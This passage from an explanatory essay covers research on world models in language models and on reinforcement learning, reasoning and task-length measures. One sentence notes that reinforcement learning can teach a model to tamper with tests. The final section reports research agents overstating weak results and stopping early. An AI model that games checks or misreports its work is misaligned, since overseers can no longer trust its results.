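A successful probe still doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. You could probably work out the weather from a supermarket's receipts by looking for ice cream and umbrellas, but the tills don't use the weather to add up the bill. Similarly, a probe may recover a fact from a vector only because the fact correlates with something else the vector encodes.

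To find out whether the model uses a fact, researchers change the model's representation of it and see what happens, which is called an *intervention*. Li and colleagues altered the vectors partway through the network until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, then let the network finish. If the model works out legal moves from its internal board, its predictions should then fit the altered board, and they did. On average, the model's list of likely moves contained 0.12 errors after the intervention, compared with 2.68 when they left the vectors alone. The intervention worked just as well for positions that no legal game could reach, so the model couldn't have been recalling similar games.

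In 2023, the researcher Neel Nanda found why the linear probes had failed. The model's vectors record whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, rather than whether it is black or white, so the same calculation finds legal moves for both sides. After he relabelled the squares as "mine", "theirs" and "empty", linear probes read the board almost perfectly, and adding a vector was enough to change a disc's owner.

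Othello-GPT is good evidence against the idea that these models only stitch sequences together. Training it to predict moves produced a *world model*, an internal representation that tracks a situation and how it would change. But the world that people write about is far bigger and messier than Othello, which has 64 squares and a few strict rules.

### Places and dates

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark tried linear probes on Llama 2, a family of ordinary language models from Meta. They gave the models the names of tens of thousands of places and used the resulting vectors to predict each place's latitude and longitude. The probe on the 70-billion-parameter model explained 91% of the variation in location for places around the world and 86% for places in the United States, but only 36% for places in New York City. Similar probes predicted dates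 for historical figures, works of art and news headlines, explaining between about 75% and 88% of the variation.

People tend to mention neighbouring towns together, so the distributional hypothesis predicts a rough map. The map might be little more than a list of which country each place belongs to. To check, Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries out of the probe's training. Its predictions for those countries were worse but still better than chance. The low score for New York is a reminder that a model can place Lisbon and Lima correctly without having a usable street plan of any city.

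A map of this kind answers only part of the octopus argument. The model did recover a real fact about the world, the arrangement of cities, from form. But Bender and Koller could reply that nothing connects the points on the map to actual cities. Someone who thinks a representation's meaning is its role will consider the arrangement most of what there is to know, while someone who agrees with Harnad will still want a connection to the senses.

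### Do different models arrive at the same picture?

If text and photographs reflect the same world, models trained on each might end up with similar representations. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed this in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), whose title refers to Plato's idea that the things we see are shadows of a more basic reality. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes the hypothesis as the idea that images, text and sounds are partial observations of the same reality, and that models converge towards that reality as they improve.

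Huh and colleagues gave pictures to vision models and their captions to language models. For each picture, they listed the ten pictures with the most similar representations in the vision model. They did the same for its caption in the language model, then counted how many of the listed pictures had their captions on the other list. The overlap was greater for more capable language models, but the highest was only about 0.16, or 1.6 items out of ten, compared with about 0.1 items expected by chance with 1,024 pairs. Huh and colleagues left open whether this was strong or weak agreement.

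Other ways of measuring similarity compare all the distances at once. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that these scores rise with a model's size even when there is no real similarity. Larger models tend to have longer vectors, which leave more room for accidental correlations. They also tend to have more layers, and because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, more layers make a high score by chance more likely. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the pictures, measured the similarity again many times, and counted only the similarity above what the shuffled data gave.

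They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between the language models' ability and one standard measure of overall similarity from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between ability and shared neighbours stayed at about 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models increasingly agree on which items are close together, but not on how far apart they are.

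The most recent test suggests that agreement between models extends beyond close neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the earlier comparison changed two things at once, because the local measure was based on which items were neighbours while the global ones were based on distances. For a fairer comparison, the paper links all the items in each model into one network with the smallest possible total link length, then counts the links that two models share. After the same correction, these networks also became more alike as models improved. The trend weakened at both the local and global scales when the lengths had to match too.

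*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers have reached no consensus on what the models are converging towards. It could be reality, but the agreement could also arise because the models train on similar data and people write captions to match pictures. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a deeper difficulty, which philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose an internal state occurs whenever a horse is present, but also when there is a cow on a dark night. The state might represent horses and sometimes be mistaken, or it might correctly represent "horse or cow in the dark". Correlations can't settle which, so a similarity score based on them can't either. The paper suggests that a better version of the hypothesis would be about what representations do in a task. This is close to what Mollo and Millière recommend, and it is also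 the reason for preferring interventions to probes.

### A map of Manhattan with impossible streets

Two studies led by Keyon Vafa looked for world models in the behaviour of trained models. The first, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024), trained transformers on routes between the 4,580 intersections of Manhattan, using pickup and drop-off points from real taxi rides. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "north, east, east". One model learned from the shortest routes and another from random ones.

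Both models did very well on the usual tests. Nearly every turn they predicted was legal, and a linear probe could recover the taxi's current intersection from the vectors. The model trained on shortest routes found the best route between new pairs of points 97% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues use a made-up game to show why a legal next move is weak evidence that a program tracks the board. Players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs deep, and any column that isn't full is a legal move. A program that picks a column at random, with no record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. To tell two positions apart, you need to look at longer sequences of moves, because the same moves may be legal in both until much later.

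They therefore ran two tests that anyone with an accurate map would pass. If two routes lead to the same intersection, with the same destination, the model should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different places, the model should identify the continuations that are possible from only one of them. They also forced detours by replacing some of the model's turns with other legal ones and letting the model continue.

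| | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random routes |
|---|---|---|
| Legal next turn | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Location readable by a probe | 91% | 99% |
| Treats two routes to the same place alike | 10% | 50% |
| Recognises continuations that tell places apart | 20% | 100% |
| Valid route, no detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid route, 1% of turns replaced | 69% | 99% |
| Valid route, 10% replaced | 8% | 100% |
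| Valid route, 50% replaced | 0% | 97% |
| Valid route, 75% replaced | 0% | 74% |

A probe could recover the taxi's location from the shortest-route model's vectors, but other tests showed that the model usually treated two routes to the same place as if they led to different places.

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the routes that the better model produced. Some streets ran in impossible directions, and others needed flyovers across the neighbourhood. When they added errors at the same rate to routes from the real map, the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan, so a few wrong turns alone don't explain the distortions.

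MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*, a news article about the study, says that detours caused all the navigation models to fail. That overstates the result for the model trained on random routes, which performed well until detours replaced most of its turns. The test of whether two routes count as the same is also strict. A model fails it by wrongly allowing a single continuation after one route but not the other, so a model with a fairly good map can still get a poor score.

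On the same tests, Li and colleagues' Othello model trained on random games did well, but the one trained on championship games did not group together most openings that led to the same board. It also failed as soon as it had to continue from unexpected moves. Vafa's explanation, quoted by MIT, is that random games show the full range of possible moves, including the bad ones that champions avoid.

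These were all small models trained for a single purpose, but Vafa and colleagues also tested large language models on puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues fixed the whole arrangement. When two different sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, it judged further statements consistently only 21% of the time. The best of the eight models reached 53%. All eight date from 2024 or earlier and lacked the later training in step-by-step reasoning, so current models would probably do better.

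### Kepler without Newton

The second study examines what a model has learned that it could apply to a new task. In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions very well. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by the force of gravity, and his laws could also be applied to many other problems. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on simulated orbits from many solar systems and asked whether it had learned the Newtonian laws behind them.

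The model predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems it had not trained on. Vafa and colleagues then trained it a little further on a small set of examples giving the force on a planet at each point. A model that already represented the quantities in Newton's laws should need very few examples to predict the rest correctly, but this one predicted the forces badly. When a program searched for the formula that best described its predictions, it found a nonsensical law of gravity that changed depending on which solar systems were in the data.

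Vafa and colleagues' general method is to look at a model's *inductive bias*, or how it fills in cases that its data don't settle. They make up many small tasks whose answers depend only on the true state of the world, such as the position on an Othello board. They train the model briefly on each task and check whether it gives the same answer to inputs that share a state. For Othello, they found that models tended to treat different boards alike when the boards had the same legal next moves.

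The two studies measured different things, so this result need not contradict Li and colleagues' discovery of a board inside the network. Li's intervention shows that the board representation determines the moves the model predicts, while Vafa's result shows that the model relies more on the list of legal moves than on the board when it learns a new task. The difference matters in practice because models that did better on Vafa's test also did better on new tasks that depended on the true state.

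The orbit experiment is a little unfair as a test. The simulations left out the planets' pull on one another, which is tiny compared with the sun's, so each planet followed an ellipse. Kepler's geometry was enough to predict these data, and representing the force would hardly have lowered the loss. Newton, by contrast, also had falling objects and tides to explain. Still, people who hope that prediction will uncover deep laws need it to do so even when a shallower rule predicts just as well, and in this experiment it didn't.

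*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) points out that a transformer the size of GPT-2 did not learn the law of gravity even when trained on 20 billion tokens of orbital data. Since more of the same data was evidently not the solution, the paper looks for one in the assumptions built into the network's design and training. If those assumptions are the cause, the failure is a problem with this set-up, not with prediction in general. Some critics go further and would design systems specifically to learn world models.

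### The same picture, drawn two ways

A badly organised network can also produce good output. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Akarsh Kumar and colleagues compared pairs of very small networks that draw the same picture. Each network takes the coordinates of a point and returns its colour. One network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose the pictures they liked and a program bred new variations from them. The researchers trained the other network in the normal way to copy the finished picture.

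The two networks produced practically identical images but were organised differently inside. In the network that had evolved to draw a skull, changing one parameter opened and closed the mouth while keeping the face symmetrical. In the trained copy, changing a parameter usually distorted several unrelated parts of the skull at once. Kumar and colleagues call this kind of organisation *fractured*, because the network handles one regularity, such as symmetry, in several disconnected pieces, and *entangled*, because features that should be independent affect each other.

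They suspect that large language models have the same fault, and that it makes them worse at generalising, being creative and learning new things. But their experiments were very different from training a language model. A network that only has to reproduce one picture does no better by representing the symmetry of faces as a rule, whereas a model that must predict trillions of tokens should do better by using one rule in many places. The Picbreeder networks were also unusual because people had selected them over many generations. The comparison does show that you can't judge how a network represents something from its output.

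### Inside Claude

In July 2026, Wes Gurnee, by then at Anthropic, and his colleagues published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which reports interventions on much larger models. They looked for internal representations that a model could put into words. For every token in the vocabulary and every layer, they calculated which change to the model's vectors would most raise the chance of that token appearing next or later in the text. They averaged the results over 1,000 varied passages to give each token a direction that represents the concept in general.

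One of their prompts was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". To answer, the model has to get from webs to spiders and from spiders to eight. "Spider" is in neither the question nor the answer, but the method found it in the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues then exchanged "spider" for "ant". If h is the model's vector, v the direction for each word and c the amount of that direction in h, the exchange is

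$$h' = h + (c_{\text{spider}} - c_{\text{ant}})\,(v_{\text{ant}} - v_{\text{spider}})$$

If h contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", then h′ contains 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant", and the rest of the vector stays the same. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

Across 50 of these two-step questions, such exchanges produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Exchanging the animals worked at earlier layers than exchanging the numbers did, which suggests that the model identifies the animal first and then uses it to find the number. This makes it less likely that the direction for "spider" contained a bit of "eight" and that the exchange inserted the answer directly.

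They also tested whether the model uses the same representation of a thing to answer different questions about it, as you would expect if it has a concept of France and not just a collection of phrases containing the word. Replacing the representation of France with that of China made the model give China's capital, language and continent instead. But across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps produced the expected answer only 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. They worked best for countries and worst for numbers. The method only covers concepts that correspond to a single token, and the model may handle small numbers in some other way.

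These results favour Piantadosi and Hill. A concept's role is how it relates to other concepts, and here a single change to an internal state altered several conclusions in the way you would expect from the concept's role. That is hard to explain if the model is haphazardly stitching text together. The results don't show that "France" in the model refers to the actual country, so Harnad's question remains open.

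The study also shows that a model can hold information it doesn't use for a given purpose. Gurnee and colleagues built an ordinary probe for the unspoken step in each question and split it into two parts. The part made up of their word directions accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the rest changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when they prevented that swap from changing the word directions. Most of what the probe found therefore played little part in reaching the answer.

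In another experiment, researchers replaced the model's internal representation of "Spanish" with that of "French" while it read a Spanish passage. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French. When asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted into the text. The model evidently represents the passage's language in more than one form and uses different forms for different tasks.

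Kumar and colleagues might see this as a kind of fracture. Gurnee and colleagues compare it with the way people do many practised things without being able to report how. They draw on global workspace theory, which holds that the brain makes a small part of its information available to many processes at once. Such a division may be efficient, but it could also let a model describe a situation correctly while acting on a different representation of it.

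Suppressing the strongest word directions had a similarly uneven effect. The model could classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice exam questions about as well as before, but with the heaviest suppression its accuracy on the two-step questions fell nearly to zero. Its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when it wrote out its working, presumably because it could then read the intermediate results in its own text.

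Anthropic ran these experiments on its own models, whose internals outsiders can't inspect, but the work has had some outside scrutiny. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the work changed partly in response to their questions, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on a model that anyone can download.

### How much of the world does a model need?

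The taxi model trained on shortest routes is the clearest example of a model that performs well but may represent little of the world. It found the best route 97% of the time, yet its predictions showed almost no consistency between routes that led to the same place. A passenger would have had no reason to doubt it until a closed road forced a detour. When one turn in a hundred was replaced, nearly a third of its routes became invalid.

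Predictors can learn more than this. In both the Manhattan and Othello experiments, the same kind of network learned a much fuller world model when its training data covered more of what could happen. Scaling up should help if it adds that kind of variety. But people mostly write down sensible routes and good moves, and rarely record what would have happened if they had done something pointless. In this respect, ordinary text is more like championship Othello than random play, and a model trained only on text has few chances to learn what happens after its own mistakes.

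## What does training by trial and error add, and does it extend to long tasks?

People write down wrong answers as well as right ones, and pretraining teaches a model to predict both. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for getting things right. Most of o3's lead over GPT-4o came from this later training.

### From attempts to an update

Reinforcement learning is simplest when a program can check the result, as with a maths problem that has a known answer or a piece of software that has to pass a set of tests. Each round has four steps:

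1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem, which differ because software picks the tokens at random.
2. A checker gives each attempt a reward, usually 1 for a correct result and 0 for anything else.
3. The training program compares each reward with the group's average.
4. It adjusts the parameters so that the tokens in above-average attempts become more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

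In GRPO, a popular method that the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2024, the weight of attempt i in the update is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the attempt's reward, $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and s is the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two succeed. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each success gets a weight of 0.75/0.433, or 1.73, and each failure gets −0.58. Other results would give these weights:

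| Successes out of eight | Weight of each success | Weight of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success counts for a lot, and a group in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails teaches the model nothing.

The rest is close to an ordinary training step. In the earlier example with three tokens, one step raised the score of the correct token, B, by 0.755. In reinforcement learning, nobody knows which token is correct. If the model happened to write B in one of the two successful attempts, the same calculation raises B's score by 1.73 × 0.755, or 1.31. If it wrote B in a failed attempt, the score falls by 0.44. Backpropagation then passes these changes on to the parameters. Most versions also limit how far one batch of attempts can move the model. With a typical limit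 of 20%, if a token in a successful attempt started with a probability of 10%, that attempt stops raising the token's probability once it reaches 12%.

Every token in an attempt gets the same weight, so training also rewards any unhelpful steps in a successful solution. This tends to average out, because useful steps occur more often in successes than in failures. More seriously, the model learns whatever passes the checker, which can include tampering with the tests.

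### Why writing out the working helps

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited amount of calculation before it produces the next token. To give the answer to 47 × 36 immediately, it has to do the whole multiplication in one pass. If it first writes that 47 × 30 is 1,410 and 47 × 6 is 282, those results become part of its input, and it only has to add them to get 1,692. A model that writes out its working can do a much longer calculation, and can also check a result or abandon an approach and try another.

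William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal (2023) proved that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only a limited class of problems, while one that first writes enough intermediate steps can in principle solve any problem an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable time. The proof shows that suitable parameters exist, but training may not find them.

Pretrained models can already reason in text to some extent. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google (2022) put a few worked solutions in the input of PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, and its score on school maths problems rose from 18% to 57%. Reinforcement learning makes models reason at much greater length, because attempts that work through a problem more carefully are more likely to earn the reward.

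OpenAI started the current wave of reasoning models with o1, which it released as a preview in September 2024. On the AIME, a hard mathematics competition for American school students, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%. When OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts, o1 reached 83%. Its scores improved with more reinforcement learning and with more time to reason about each problem.

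OpenAI kept its method secret, but DeepSeek published one with its R1 model in January 2025. For an experimental version, R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a pretrained model without first training it on worked solutions. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and in some passages it went back and corrected its own work, although the training did not reward length or self-correction.

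### One bit at a time

Reinforcement learning extracts very little information from each attempt. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares it with pretraining for an answer that is one token long. If the model gave the correct token a probability of p, finding out which token was correct provides log₂(1/p) bits of information. Finding out only whether the model's own guess was right provides, on average,

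$$H(p)=p\log_2\frac{1}{p}+(1-p)\log_2\frac{1}{1-p}$$

This can never exceed one bit.

| Chance of a correct answer | Bits from seeing the answer | Bits from pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.0002 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 25% | 2.0 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 0.47 |

Pass-or-fail feedback looks reasonably good in the bottom three rows, but a model spends most of its training at success rates far from those. Scaling laws suggest that raising the success rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 takes about as much compute as raising it from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Real attempts also run to tens of thousands of tokens but earn only one reward each, whereas pretraining supplies the right answer at every token.

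If a model solves a problem 1% of the time and attempts it in groups of eight, only about one group in 13 will contain a success. The model learns nothing from the others. This is why developers use reinforcement learning after pretraining and try to choose problems that are neither too easy nor too hard. Systems that learn Go by playing against themselves get this balance automatically, because an equally strong opponent keeps the chance of winning near one half.

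The few bits of information in a reward can still be useful. Much of what a model could learn from the web is useless, such as the favourite colour of somebody called Bob, whereas the reward depends on whether the model did the task. Dwarkesh Patel adds that a web page may explain how to do a job but rarely includes the thoughts of somebody making and correcting mistakes, and that even then the mistakes would not be the model's own.

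### Does it create abilities or draw them out?

If reinforcement learning needs some successes to start from, perhaps it only makes a model do more reliably what it could already do occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts (k) at each problem and counting the problem as solved if any attempt was right, a measure called pass@k.

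A hypothetical example with two problems shows how the results can flip. Before reinforcement learning, the model solves the first problem in 5% of attempts and the second in 2%. After it, the model solves the first in 90% of attempts and the second in 0.01%.

| | Average with 1 attempt | Average with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 3.5% | 99.7% |
| After | 45.0% | 51.3% |

Real models followed this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

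Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the models' working on the hardest AIME problems and found at least one valid solution from the base model in five of the six clear cases it had got right, and from the trained model in four of six. They concluded that current reinforcement learning produces no new ways of reasoning and even loses some of the rarer ones. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, did widen the range of problems the model could solve.

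Several groups have disputed this:

- Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) counted a maths problem as solved only if another model judged the working correct as well as the answer. Reinforcement learning then helped at every number of attempts, which suggests that the base models had benefited from right answers with bad reasoning.
- Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) trained a small model for over 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. It learned to solve some logic puzzles that the base model never solved however many attempts it had.
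- Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025) taught a model some made-up operations on strings of letters. After reinforcement learning on pairs of operations, it could also manage longer combinations, which ordinary training on correct solutions did not achieve.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model if it presents problems in a suitable order. This would fit the table of bits, because a problem the model has almost no chance of solving becomes learnable once training on easier problems has raised that chance.

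Whether an ability counts as new depends a lot on the length of the task. Suppose a job has 50 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will finish the job about once in a million billion attempts. If reinforcement learning raises its success rate on each step to 98%, it will finish 36% of the time. The base model could already do each step some of the time, but nobody would have said it could do the job. So Yue and colleagues could be right about short problems while reinforcement learning still lets models do long tasks they could never do before. That is roughly what the moderate version of the scaling hypothesis requires, but it doesn't support the boldest version.

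### What happens when developers do more of it?

Devvrit Khatri and colleagues (2025) looked for an equivalent of pretraining's scaling laws in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, using more than 400,000 hours of computing on graphics chips. They found that the share of problems a model solves follows an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{mid}/C)^B}$$

R₀ is the success rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, C_mid is the compute that gets the model halfway from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. For example, if a model starts at 30% with a ceiling of 60% and B is 1, it reaches 45% at C_mid. Ten times that compute takes it to 57.3%, and a hundred times takes it to 59.7%.

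With a stable method, performance in the first half of a run of 100,000 GPU-hours predicted performance in the second half well. Many design choices changed only how quickly the model approached its maximum performance, but some raised that maximum, as did a better base model. A larger model from Meta surpassed the final performance of an 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the compute. Zelin Tan and colleagues (2025) also found, in models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, that larger models learned more from the same compute and data, though this advantage seemed to be levelling off. Pretraining and reinforcement learning are therefore partly complementary.

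Toby Ord thinks reinforcement learning is too expensive to drive progress for long. Reading OpenAI's charts for o1, he estimated in 2025 that increasing reinforcement learning 10,000-fold gives about the same improvement as increasing the time spent on each answer a hundredfold. The early gains were cheap because reinforcement learning was a tiny share of the training budget, so a developer could multiply it by ten with little effect on the total cost. Once it takes up half of the budget, as xAI suggested it did for Grok 4, the next tenfold increase makes the whole project more than five times as expensive. Longer reasoning is also expensive, because users have to pay for it each time.

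Ord is right that such cheap increases can't continue. But his slope comes from one model on one set of problems, and Khatri's results suggest that a better method or a better base model can change the curve. The comparison also leaves out how the two kinds of compute interact, since a model can only make good use of a long time to think if training has taught it how.

### Measuring the length of a task

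METR's *time horizon* is the most widely quoted measure of whether such gains carry over to longer work. METR pays programmers to do software tasks, records how long they take, and then has AI models attempt the same tasks. One task, speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies, took programmers about eight hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

For each model, METR fits a curve to the successes and failures. It can be written as

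$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{b}}$$

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes people a time t, h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of four hours and b equal to 1, the model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. A model with a "four-hour horizon" therefore fails one in five of the tasks that take an hour. It also need not work for four hours, since the time is what a person would need.

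Lee reports these values for the 50% horizon:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | about 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (5 to 66) |

The horizon doubled about every five months from GPT-4 to GPT-5. After that, the measurements start to become unreliable. The central estimates imply that it doubled every three months between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, but the range for Opus 4.6 allows a doubling time anywhere from eight months (at its low end) to about six weeks (at its high end).

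METR can measure a model accurately only if the suite includes plenty of tasks that are too hard for it. The hardest tasks in this suite took people about 30 hours, and there were few of them. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6 to eight or 20 hours. In May 2026 METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks, so it gave Claude Mythos Preview only a lower limit, "at least 16 hours".

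The horizon is much shorter if users need a model to succeed more than half the time. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), gives Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of four hours, meaning it succeeds on 80% of tasks of that length. Ord has calculated that if an agent had the same small chance of ruining a task in every minute, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon about a seventieth. A model with a 12-hour 50% horizon would then have a 99% horizon of about ten minutes.

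METR updated the suite in November 2026 with longer tasks and some more open-ended ones, and reported the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information as reporting that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. This fits the earlier trend but deserves less confidence than the older values of a few hours. Lee calculates that timing one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, if METR could find a programmer with the time. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes the lengths of the added tasks as estimates.

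### Is the time horizon a sensible measure?

In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis praise the tasks but call it arbitrary to measure models by how long the tasks take people. The time people need to count the words in a passage depends mostly on its length, which does little to predict whether a model will count them correctly. With a different mixture of counting and question-answering tasks, GPT-4's four minutes could easily have been 30 seconds or 20 minutes. Marcus and Davis also object to applying a result about software to everything else. Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon and Leonard Cohen took years over "Hallelujah", so it is hard to see where songwriting would go on the chart.

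Marcus and Davis are right that a time horizon depends on the tasks as well as the model, since no model can do everything that takes a person an hour. But METR gives every model the same kinds of task, so a different mixture would probably have moved GPT-4's and GPT-5's horizons in the same direction. That makes the growth from minutes to hours harder to dispute than the exact figures. Marcus and Davis also dismissed people who expected models to handle messy tasks of more than an hour within a year. Models went well past an hour in that time on well-specified programming tasks, but the best evidence on messy work comes from the AI companies themselves.

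### Inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often coding agents complete, without human help, the tasks that its researchers give them. An agent is a model that can take a series of actions, such as editing files and running programs. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI warned that some of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over.

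These figures can be roughly converted to METR's scale by counting two to four hours as 2.8 hours and four to eight as 5.7. METR's curve then gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, which is a doubling every five months, close to the older METR trend. The 80% horizon barely changes, from about 13 minutes to about 16. This last result is shaky because it extends the curve to tasks much shorter than those used to fit it, but it suggests that agents have become much better at completing long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones.

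Naam reaches a similar conclusion from more detailed data. After allowing for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible, he puts the 80% horizon at about nine minutes for work inside Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's tasks and the latest capability scores are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Some of the gap arises because METR's programmers are skilled but new to the code, and somebody who knows it well might be up to ten times faster. Researchers presumably also do many of the easy jobs themselves or don't count them. Even so, the tasks an agent can do reliably at work are probably shorter than METR's chart suggests.

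Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. The Russian technology site iXBT reports some figures in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Kind of work | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing | 29% |
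| Writing code that runs finished models | 25% |

When tasks are grouped more broadly, agents completed 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Ease of checking can't fully explain these results, because agents did worse on infrastructure than on communication even though code is much easier to check. Programs that serve models to millions of users are large and have many interacting parts, and a test may miss a fault in a change.

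The researchers still valued the agents highly. In October the median researcher used about $2,400 worth of them a day at OpenAI's list prices, and 27 of 28 said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer using a model from 2024. This level of use somewhat supports Ord's point that the cost moves from training to use, though researchers at OpenAI don't pay the list price.

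People can benefit from a better model even when it can't finish a job alone. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster. METR randomly assigned them to work with Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Reinforcement learning suits this sort of task because the goal is fixed and success can be measured by timing the program.

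### Long tasks and open-ended ones

A task is open-ended if part of the job is deciding what to do and what would count as having done it. Length is a separate property, since watching a training run for a day is not open-ended and choosing a title for a novel is, even though it can be quick. METR's original suite measured length, using tasks with clear instructions and easily checked results.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested the harder combination by giving agents the main research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 worth of model use for each project, and further credits for experiments. They could search the web but could not look up the answers, which had not been published. The researchers who wrote the original papers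 then reviewed the agents' papers as they would any conference submission.

The agents wrote all the code, ran the experiments and produced complete papers without human help, but reviewers rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed hypotheses much like the original ones, then tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and did not change course substantially afterwards.

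Both agents finished hours early with more than half of the model budget unspent, although their papers had failed every round of review by other AI systems. Those reviewers had identified many of the faults that human reviewers found later. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. People do this too, but a good researcher with half the budget left would usually run a better experiment.

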